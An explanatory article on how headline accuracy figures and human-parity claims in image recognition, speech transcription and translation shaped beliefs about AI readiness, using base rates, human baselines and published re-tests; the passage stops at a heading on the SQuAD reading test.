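# How headline accuracy figures shaped beliefs about AI readiness for deployment

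## What an accuracy figure says and what it leaves out

A headline accuracy figure is a single number, such as 95% accuracy or a 5.9% error rate, that summarises how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task. Since about 2015, companies and university laboratories have used such figures to announce that software recognises images, transcribes speech, reads, translates or does professional work as well as people do. Companies and governments also rely partly on test results when making decisions about releasing AI models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hazards that developers seldom measure, warns that in safety-sensitive work a benchmark score can become the de facto justification for deployment.

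Whether an accuracy score can support a claim about readiness for deployment depends on what it counts. Much of the confusion comes from a few ratios that sound alike but have different denominators.

### Four counts and the ratios built on them

Take a test that sorts people into ill and healthy. (Software that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden works the same way.) Every answer is one of four kinds. A true positive (TP) is an ill person whom the test flags, and a false positive (FP) is a healthy person whom it flags. A false negative (FN) is an ill person whom it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy person whom it leaves alone. From the four counts come the standard measures:

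- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all answers that are right
- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true cases that the test catches, which machine-learning papers also call recall
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone
- base rate, or prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), how common true cases are in the group
- positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct

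In a hypothetical example, a town screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have, using a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a town tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill, and the test gives the correct result for 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy. Its accuracy is 95%, but a person who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of being ill. Healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so the test produces 495 false positives and only 95 true ones. A negative result is much more reliable, since only 5 of the 9,410 people who receive one are ill. A test that called everyone healthy would have an accuracy of 99% but would miss all 100 ill people.

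Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general relation:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With a base rate of 50%, the town's test would have a positive predictive value of 95%. Developers often test at a similar base rate. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, report that in studies submitted for regulatory approval, about half the patients commonly have the disease, mainly because a realistic mix would require very large samples. They also describe an approved tool for spotting blood clots in the lungs. At a base rate of 3%, 63% of its alarms would be false.

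Accuracy can move with the mix of patients too. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, write it as a weighted average:

accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

In a study, researchers set the weights that sensitivity and specificity carry in the accuracy figure when they decide how many sick and how many healthy people to recruit. For example, the exercise electrocardiogram, a test for coronary disease, has a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%. Its accuracy is 89% among patients of whom 5% have the disease and 63% among patients of whom 90% do. In the invented town, sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, so accuracy stays at 95% whatever the base rate, but an alarm is much less likely to be correct when the base rate is low.

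Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Most systems produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Monaghan and colleagues rework data on 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies, 499 of whom had a clinically significant cancer. At a low cut-off, a blood-based measure catches 489 of the cancers and raises 1,400 false alarms. Its accuracy is 35%, far below the 77% one would get by declaring every man free of cancer. At a higher cut-off, sensitivity drops from 98% to 72% and specificity rises from 16% to 57%. Accuracy climbs to about 60%, but the number of missed cancers rises from 10 to about 140. A urologist who wants to spare some men a biopsy while missing hardly any cancers would choose the lower cut-off, despite its lower accuracy.

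### Word error rate

Transcription needs another measure, since there are no cases to catch. The usual one is word error rate (WER). A person writes down what was actually said, a program lines this reference up with the machine's transcript, and the errors are counted against the length of the reference:

WER = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words actually spoken

Inserted words count as errors, so the word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%. If software drops the word "no" from the ten-word sentence "The patient has no chest pain and is sleeping well," its WER is 10%, which a developer could fairly announce as 90% accuracy, but the transcript wrongly records chest pain. Dropping "the" instead would give the same score without changing the meaning.

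The problem extends beyond invented sentences. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians judge 298 faulty transcripts of patients' remarks by how far each error would change their understanding of the patient's condition. WER tracked those judgements poorly, as did more elaborate measures of textual similarity. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of the items before discussing the rest, so clinical harm is also hard to score. *SITAR* (2026), which proposes a replacement measure, includes two sentences about booking a flight. Dropping one "not" gives both a WER of 5.26%, although it reverses the traveller's reason in one and the choice of flight in the other.

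In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added steady background noise to 272 acted medical consultations, transcribed both the original and noisy versions, and had a language model turn each transcript into a clinical note. Mild noise raised the word error rate (WER) by 0.71 percentage points, from 16.5% to 17.3%, while the share of notes rated unsafe doubled from 13.6% to 27.2%. The error rate alone would have given little sign of this change. Another language model rated the notes against a reference that physicians had checked, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

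People still use word error rate (WER) because it is easy to calculate and repeatable, and because it ranks two systems on the same recordings. It does not measure how much the mistakes matter.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and human parity

Most headline figures come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with agreed answers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as data and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. If two programs label the same thousand photographs, the better score is informative even if the photographs are unusual. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, sets a stricter standard than comparison requires. It says the task should match its real use, and the data should represent what the system will encounter there.

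A human baseline is people's score on the same test, and human parity is the claim that a system's score equals or beats it. Setting the baseline involves several choices that aren't apparent from the word "human".

A human baseline depends on who is tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human abilities, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions and tools as the machine. The baseline for GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, comes from experts with doctorates, who answer 65% of the questions correctly according to *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief for policymakers. A representative sample of adults would presumably do far worse, so a system could pass that baseline long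 before it matched the experts. By 2026 this hardly mattered for the leading systems, which answer such questions as well as specialists, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The human figure usually quoted for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, came from a single annotator.

How an algorithm compares with pathologists also depends on how much time the pathologists had. CAMELYON16, a contest held in 2015 and 2016, compared algorithms and pathologists at finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 129 slides. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen slide without it. The review *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery* gives an AUC of 0.810 for pathologists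 under a time limit and 0.966 for reading without one. The best algorithm reached 0.994, and the top five averaged 0.960. On average, then, the top five did much better than the pathologists under a time limit and about as well as reading without one. Which comparison is fair depends on how pathologists work in a particular hospital, which the contest could not establish.

An accuracy figure also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose three readers are each right 80% of the time and err independently of one another. Their average is 80%, but their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, so a system that is right 85% of the time beats their average but not their majority vote. In transcription, the score can depend on whether "um" counts as a word. When Ellis and colleagues removed such sounds from their 298 faulty transcripts, 20 of them became perfect.

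*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state details about the human baseline that a headline accuracy figure leaves out: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and how their test differed from the model's.

### From a score to readiness for use

Suppose the baseline is fair and the system beats it. Four things still have to be true before anyone can call the system ready:

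1. The test measures the task that the system will do.
2. The score holds at new sites and for all groups of people.
3. People work well with the system.
4. Outcomes improve.

A headline figure bears only on the first of these, and even there it must be accompanied by an argument that the test resembles the task. Salaudeen and colleagues ask what a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. In their view, a high GPQA score largely supports the claim that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives little support to a claim of general graduate-level reasoning, which would call for tests with open-ended problems and subjects outside science.

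External validation means testing a system on data from places or people that its developers did not use to build it. Scores often change in these tests because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the system and the data it processes in use, such as images from other scanners, speech in other accents, or records of sicker patients. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test but concede that the population can shift them in practice, which is important for AI systems. An average can also hide a subgroup gap, a difference in error rate between groups. A system that is right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 77% of the time for the rest has an accuracy of 95%. Klontzas and colleagues therefore tell radiologists to test even approved tools on their own hospital's patients and to look separately at vulnerable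 groups.

The third step concerns a pair, a person and a machine, whom the benchmark never tested together. Imagine a doctor who catches 90% of tumours and software that catches 95%. If the doctor examines every scan with full attention and the two err independently, together they miss only 0.5%. If the doctor stops looking whenever the software is silent, they miss at least 5%. The second pattern is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, when it is wrong. (Independence is an optimistic assumption, since hard scans are often hard for both, and two sets of false alarms add up as well.)

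Data on outcomes arrive last. Klontzas and colleagues list deaths, days in hospital, waiting times and the cancers that surface between two rounds of screening, and they point out that some of these take years to collect. The accuracy figure is ready on the day of the announcement, which is probably one reason people find it so persuasive.

Benchmark scores still have some value. Salaudeen and colleagues grant that methods that did better on benchmarks also tended to produce better models for other tasks. But the gap between benchmark scores and performance in actual use has not closed as systems have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evaluation gap", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can do and the real tasks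 they can do reliably.

### Calibration error

Calibration error here means the gap, in either direction, between how well people expect a system to perform after reading an accuracy figure and how well it performs in use. A hospital that expects software to catch 95% of fractures and finds that it catches 85% has overestimated it by ten percentage points. A hospital that expected 70% and rejected the same software has underestimated it by fifteen points, which also leaves its patients worse off.

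The error can occur even when the test performs as advertised. If the town's doctors hear that their test is "95% accurate", some may conclude that 95% of its alarms are right, when only 16% are.

Machine-learning researchers use "calibration" for something else, a property of the model's own probabilities. A model is well calibrated in their sense if about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% chance of disease turn out to have it. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for disease, 0 for none), so lower is better. A model that gives each of the town's 10,000 people a 1% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated in this technical sense but doesn't identify who is sick. A mayor who bought it to find the sick would have a large calibration error in the other sense. The two senses can also be linked. *A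 Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (2024) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which users understood an AI system more accurately when it showed how likely it was to be wrong.

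## Human-parity claims in vision and speech, and what re-testing found

Two of the best-known human-parity claims of the 2010s came from Microsoft. In February 2015, four of its researchers reported software that mislabelled 4.94% of a set of photographs, compared with 5.1% for a person. In 2016, a different team reported software that transcribed telephone calls about as accurately as professionals, with a word error rate (WER) of 5.8% compared with their 5.9%. The margins were only 0.16 and 0.1 percentage points, so both claims depended heavily on where the human figures came from.

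### ImageNet in 2015

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and submitted answers for 100,000 others, whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could guess five categories for each photograph, and its answer was correct if they included the one official label. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses was correct. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014.

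He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, brought the error down to 4.94% by combining six neural networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71%, which was worse than the human figure. The combined system made no mistakes in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it failed on 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. He and colleagues claimed in their subtitle to have surpassed human-level performance, but wrote near the end of the paper that the result does not show that machine vision is better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors with everyday objects.

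The 5.1% human error rate came from one person. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category. One annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the Google program that won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 from the test set and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's error rate on those photographs. Kaiming He and colleagues describe how the better annotator worked but do not mention the other one.

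The annotator's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 photographs, which gives it a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. That margin is roughly seven times the gap between the annotator and Microsoft's system, so the comparison could not show which was better.

Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the human annotator's mistakes to fine distinctions between similar animals (the test includes more than 100 breeds of dog) and another 24% to not knowing that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused none of the annotator's mistakes, and with colour-filtered photographs, which caused at most one. The annotator's 5.1% error rate therefore mostly reflects limited knowledge of dogs and of the list, which is not what most people would take "human-level vision" to mean.

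The two annotators also tended to miss different photographs. Of the 204 that both labelled, they were both wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. The 2.4% is optimistic, since nobody would know in advance which annotator to believe. Still, it gives some idea of how much the date of parity depends on which humans are used for comparison. Software had passed the weaker annotator by 2014, the stronger one in 2015, and the pair's optimistic figure by 2017, when the winning program had an error of 2.25%.

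### Baidu and the test server

The Register (2015) reports that by June, error rates had reached 4.94% for Microsoft, 4.8% for Google and 4.58% for the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu's paper *Deep Image* (2015) also cites the human figure of 5.1%.

Baidu had broken the contest's rules, which let contestants send answers to the organisers' server at most twice a week. On 2 June 2015, ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November and mid-May, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in that time.

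The limit exists because a team that submits often can use the scores it gets back to keep whatever changes happen to suit those particular photographs, even though the labels are secret. Matthew Zeiler, the head of the AI company Clarifai, explained this to the Wall Street Journal, according to Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015). Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake.

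The extra submissions could have raised Baidu's score by luck alone. On 100,000 photographs, the highest scorer among 200 equally good programs would appear about 0.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. That is roughly Baidu's lead over Google, and less than half its lead over the human figure. This is only a rough guide, because deliberate tuning could have gained more than luck, but it suggests that the differences between the companies had become too small for the test to measure reliably.

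### New photographs and better-trained people

Other researchers had kept to the submission limit, but they too had been adjusting their models to the same photographs for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set to check how much this mattered (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same years, and gave paid online workers the original instructions for checking the labels. The 10,000 new photographs should have been as hard to classify as the old ones.

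Every model did worse on the new test images. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess per image, and from 96% to 90% with five. Recht and colleagues note that the six-point drop with five guesses equals about five years of progress.

To find the cause, they split the change in a model's error into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

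Here L(S) is the model's error on the old test set and L(S′) is its error on the new one. L(D) and L(D′) are the errors it would make on an unlimited supply of photographs chosen the old way and the new way, respectively.

- L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning models to the old photographs.
- L(D) − L(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the two sets.
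- L(D′) − L(S′) is the luck of the draw, which for 10,000 photographs amounts to about one percentage point either way.

Chance variation is too small to explain a drop of 11 points. The newest models lost slightly less than the others, but they should have lost the most if tuning were to blame, because their designers had the most chances to learn from the old test. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation is a difference in distribution between the two sets. Recht and colleagues conclude that their photographs were slightly harder, even though they had followed the original collection procedure closely. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

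The ranking of models on ImageNet held up under re-testing, so the benchmark was still useful for choosing between two models. But their accuracy scores depended on small decisions about which photographs to keep. This weakens claims of human parity, which rely on the scores themselves.

Recht and colleagues did not test people, so it remained possible that the new photographs were harder for everyone. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) settled this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* and also changed the scoring. Three of them spent three months reviewing 182,597 answers that 72 models had given for some 40,000 photographs. They found that 18.2% of the original photographs had more than one correct label. One shows people in wedding clothes in front of a fence, and its official label is "picket fence". Allowing five guesses makes up for this, but it also lets a program that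 detects a turtle name all five of ImageNet's kinds of turtle and be sure of a point. Shankar and colleagues instead allowed one guess and accepted any correct label.

Five people then took the test, all of whom co-wrote the paper. They practised for about two months, wrote a guide to the confusing categories, and could look at 100 example pictures per category rather than 13. Each labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the old set and half from the new, which took a median of 36 hours.

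| Accuracy with one guess | Old photographs | New photographs | Old, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used model | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best model in 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Labeller A (lowest score) | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

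The labellers did equally well on both sets, to within one percentage point, while the models lost between five and eight points on the new photographs. So the new photographs were not harder for people, and the drop that Recht and colleagues had found was a weakness of the models. Three of the five labellers beat the best model of 2020 on the old photographs, though only Labeller E did so by much, and all five beat it on the new ones. The labellers were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared.

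People made most of their errors on animals. Of the ten photographs that all five labellers got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 photographs that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects, such as a cup and a nail.

This study's result also depends on which people it tested. They were computer scientists who were motivated to do well and knew ImageNet better than almost anybody. Three of them had seen the test photographs months earlier while checking labels, although Labeller E had not. An untrained person would do far worse, as the second annotator of 2014 suggests. Shankar and colleagues showed that careful, trained people were still ahead five years after the announcement, and that allowing five guesses and comparing against a single annotator had made the software look better than it was.

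As models kept improving, the labels became the main obstacle to measuring them. *Are we done with ImageNet?*, from about the same time, collected new labels for the old photographs and found that recent gains were substantially smaller on these than on the official labels. By 2022 the best models were right about 97% of the time when any correct label counted. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the remaining mistakes and found that in nearly half of them the model had given a valid label that earlier reviewers had missed. About 40% were errors that a human reviewer found obvious.

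### Errors by skin type and sex

Shankar and colleagues broke their results down by what a photograph showed. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used skin tone and sex to break down the error rates of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a picture of the face. The programs were wrong at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

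The usual test sets would have done little to reveal this. Buolamwini and Gebru classified the faces in two common test sets by skin type and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other were lighter-skinned. With so few darker-skinned faces in the test, a company could correctly report high overall accuracy for a product that failed a third of the time for some users.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products that customers could already buy. They found a fault that re-running the old tests would not have exposed, because finding it required a test set with a different mix of faces. The study was not a re-test of the ImageNet claim, since the task and the programs were different.

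### Microsoft and the telephone calls

The speech claim concerns recorded telephone calls that NIST, the US standards institute, used in an evaluation in 2000. The recordings are in two parts of about 21,000 words each. In the Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4% for such calls. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced it to a "personal communication" with no data behind it, and decided to measure the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings each week to a commercial transcription company, where one person typed a transcript and another listened again and corrected it. One week the researchers included the NIST calls without saying so. The transcribers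 had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The revised version of the paper, from February 2017, reported rates of 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

A difference of 0.1 percentage points on 21,000 words is about 21 words. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), a follow-up by two members of the Microsoft team, reports that the differences between people and machine were not statistically significant. The result therefore justified the word "parity" but not the original paper's remark that the system "edges past the human benchmark".

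The baseline measured what a customer of a transcription company would have received, from people who did not know they were being tested. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between that company and software. It is less useful as an estimate of how well people can understand a telephone call, though many readers would have taken it as one.

### IBM measures again

IBM had a competing system, and its researchers thought 5.9% was rather high. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired the transcription company Appen to transcribe the same calls more carefully. Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their earlier work, studied the guidelines behind the official transcripts. Each then produced a full transcript, and a senior colleague checked all three. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times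 as long as the recordings.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system was better than Microsoft's on both Switchboard and CallHome, and would have been superhuman by Microsoft's baseline. But Saon and colleagues wrote that human parity was attainable but not yet achieved on Switchboard, and "a distant dream" on CallHome.

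Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers used the best of three transcribers, chosen by their scores on the test itself. If IBM had used its weakest transcriber, its system would have won narrowly on Switchboard, even after the senior colleague's corrections. The choice makes no difference on CallHome, where all three transcribers comfortably beat both systems even before anyone had checked their work.

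CallHome is much harder because its calls are between friends and relatives, who mumble, use names that nobody else knows and refer to things they both remember. Strangers speak more formally and explain themselves. Sometimes a second person also joins a CallHome call on the same telephone. The systems were also trained on little speech of this kind. IBM trained its system on nearly 2,000 hours of speech, of which 15 hours came from CallHome.

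From Switchboard to CallHome, the error rate rose by 1.7 percentage points for IBM's best transcriber, 4.8 for IBM's system and 5.4 for Microsoft's transcribers. Stolcke and Droppo suggest this is because Microsoft's transcribers received the calls as the software did, in short pieces with one speaker at a time, whereas IBM's transcribers could apparently hear the whole conversation. IBM's transcribers could therefore get used to a voice and work out a strange name from what came later. IBM's best transcriber also left out fewer words, dropping "I" 20 times on CallHome, compared with 73 times for Microsoft's transcribers. It seems that people with time and context can overcome much of the difficulty of family conversation, and that the software in 2017 could make little use of either.

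Stolcke and Droppo accept that IBM's experiment came closer to the limits of human accuracy, but they reply that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would do even better. They ask where one should "draw the line on human effort". I see no factual disagreement here that another measurement could settle.

 

Microsoft compared its software with ordinary paid transcription, while IBM used the stricter standard of what careful people can do. Later in 2017 Microsoft reported a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, level with IBM's best transcriber, so its software had also met the stricter standard on that half of the test.

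### Whether the mistakes are alike

Stolcke and Droppo compared the errors in Microsoft's human and machine transcripts and found them surprisingly similar, which matching error rates alone would not show. The errors in both were mostly in short words such as "a", "and" and "it". Callers who were hard for the machine to transcribe also tended to be hard for people, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. The main exception was that the machine often wrote "uh-huh" where the caller had said "uh". Speakers use "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on talking and "uh" to ask them to wait, and people seldom confuse the two.

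They also ran an informal guessing game at a speech-processing conference. Visitors saw the correct text of an utterance beside a human and a machine transcript that differed from each other, and guessed which was which. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. The visitors could not hear the recordings, so the game shows only that the mistakes looked alike in writing.

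Saon and colleagues had also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard callers in the test appear in the standard training data, apparently by oversight, so a system could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked and found that Microsoft's system had a lower error rate on the familiar callers (5.9%) than on the unfamiliar ones (7.5%). But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the voices, showed nearly the same difference (6.0% against 7.7%), so the four unfamiliar callers were probably just harder to understand. With only four of them, though, Stolcke and Droppo could easily have missed a small advantage for the machine.

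### Faults in the answer key

All these figures count differences from an official transcript, which people also typed. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a professional linguist review and correct the official Switchboard transcript. Most of the changes involved contractions. A script had turned every "I'm" into "I am", so mishearing one short word could count as two errors. Faria and colleagues also stopped penalising systems for leaving out sounds such as "uh-huh".

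A newer IBM research system had an error rate of 4.3% with the official key and 2.3% with the corrected key and scoring. This two-point difference is more than twice the largest gap between any of the Switchboard figures that Microsoft and IBM had disagreed about. The corrections would have lowered the human error rates of 2016 and 2017 too, and these results don't show whether people or machines would have had the lower error rate.

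Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts from human services in early 2022 and scored them in the same way. The two best had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, at $2.75 and $1.25 a minute. Commercial software from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft had error rates from 4.5% to 9.7% and cost a few cents a minute. IBM's research system, at 2.3%, was now clearly ahead of the paid transcribers, and Microsoft's product was about level with them. But IBM's researchers had acknowledged that most of the test callers were in their training data and that they had adjusted settings on the test set, so the 2.3% figure somewhat overstates the system's accuracy.

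This is unsurprising, because human transcripts are unreliable. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of the transcripts for the much larger collection from which Switchboard researchers draw their training data, and found that careful correction had changed about 5% of the words. Transcribers were especially likely to miss words where a caller stammered or restarted a sentence.

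### The benchmarks in 2026

ImageNet's organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, and by 2026 its photographs were of little use for evaluating the best models. However, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (September 2026) still gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5%, without mentioning that the figure came from one annotator. It also names ResNet, the winner of the 2015 contest, as the first program to do better, although He and colleagues had already reported their 4.94% error in February of that year.

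Switchboard also has little room left to measure improvement. In an older study of similar calls, which Stolcke and Droppo cite, very careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of the words. When a system's error rate is 2.3%, it is hard to tell whether a further improvement reflects more accurate recognition or a closer match to one linguist's habits. Error rates can be much higher on other kinds of speech. On the acted medical consultations that Jiang and colleagues used in 2026, the error rate was 16.5% before they added any noise. The recordings and scoring differ from Switchboard's, but doctors are more likely to need transcripts of consultations than of calls like those in Switchboard.

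The re-tests were good at checking whether a claim held on its own terms. They showed that the ImageNet claim depended on one annotator and a generous scoring rule, and that the speech claim held for routine transcription of Switchboard calls but not against careful listeners on CallHome. Except for *Gender Shades* and the purchases by Faria and colleagues, they tested research systems, and none of them examined how a system performed in someone's daily work. A better answer key for Switchboard makes the scores more accurate, but they still measure performance only on Switchboard. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* cites computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that researchers had competed for years to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

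Faria and colleagues measured one small part of the difference between test conditions and real use. Researchers usually give their systems Switchboard calls already cut into utterances at the points marked in the reference transcript, but real calls are not divided in advance. Google's commercial service had an error rate of 5.1% on the pre-cut utterances and 6.4% on the whole recordings.

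## Human-parity claims in language, from translation to professional work

Software that recognizes images or transcribes telephone calls can be scored against an answer key, even if the key contains mistakes. But a sentence can have many good translations, so somebody has to judge the output of translation software, and the result depends on who judges and how much of the text they see. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. By August, two other teams had challenged the way the translations were judged.

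### Translation from Chinese to English

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) used a standard test set of 2,001 sentences from news stories. They hired bilingual online crowd workers, who saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations.

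| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's research system | 69.0 |
| Human translation made for the study | 68.5 |
| Google's output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Human translation supplied with the test set | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
| Google's public service, October 2017 | 54.1 |

The research system, which merged the output of nine models, scored level with the better of two human translations and well above the worse one. Hassan and colleagues knew that the worse translation contained errors and based their parity claim on the better one, which was the stricter choice. But customers could not use this system, and the public service available to them scored 13 points lower.

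Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that none exists, because judges who miss subtle errors will rate a good translation and a mediocre one alike. Collecting more ratings (at least 1,827 per system) reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make the judges more observant. Hassan and colleagues did not extend their claim to other languages or kinds of text, and they expected the software to keep making mistakes.

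Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators, who chose the better of a human and a machine version. When they judged single sentences against the Chinese source, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 cases where they had a preference, which is not significantly different from chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178. Other translators saw only the English and chose the version that read better. They preferred the human version for single sentences (106 of 172) and more strongly for whole articles (99 of 143).

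One of the articles was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The software translated each sentence separately and gave the app three names, including "Twitter Move Car". Someone who reads one sentence at a time can't notice that the name changes.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) criticized the test set because half of its Chinese sentences were translations of English news, made for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences first written in Chinese scored about 13% higher than the translated ones on a standard measure of vocabulary variety. For half of the test, the software was therefore translating simpler text back into its original language.

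Toral and colleagues had five people rank translations of 503 sentences, shown in order with the neighbouring sentences visible. The human translation ranked clearly higher on text first written in Chinese. On text first written in English, the machine translation ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found a similar pattern. Crowd workers had rated the human translation about 5 points higher on the Chinese originals, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

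The judges' expertise also affected the results. Two of the five were professional translators, and they rated the human translation above the machine's by a much wider margin than the three other bilinguals did. The professionals also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even 0.25 is low, so a handful of judges can't establish how large the gap was.

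Neither reply repeated Microsoft's experiment exactly, as Läubli and colleagues acknowledge, and both used few judges. But they found different weaknesses and reached the same conclusion, that the software matched people when non-translators judged isolated sentences, many of them back-translations. A newspaper deciding whether to publish the software's output would have needed to know how whole articles read to its subscribers. Language models in 2026 can take in an entire document before translating it, so giving one app three names is mostly a fault of the 2018 design. The choice of judges and source text still affects any comparison.

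### The SQuAD reading test

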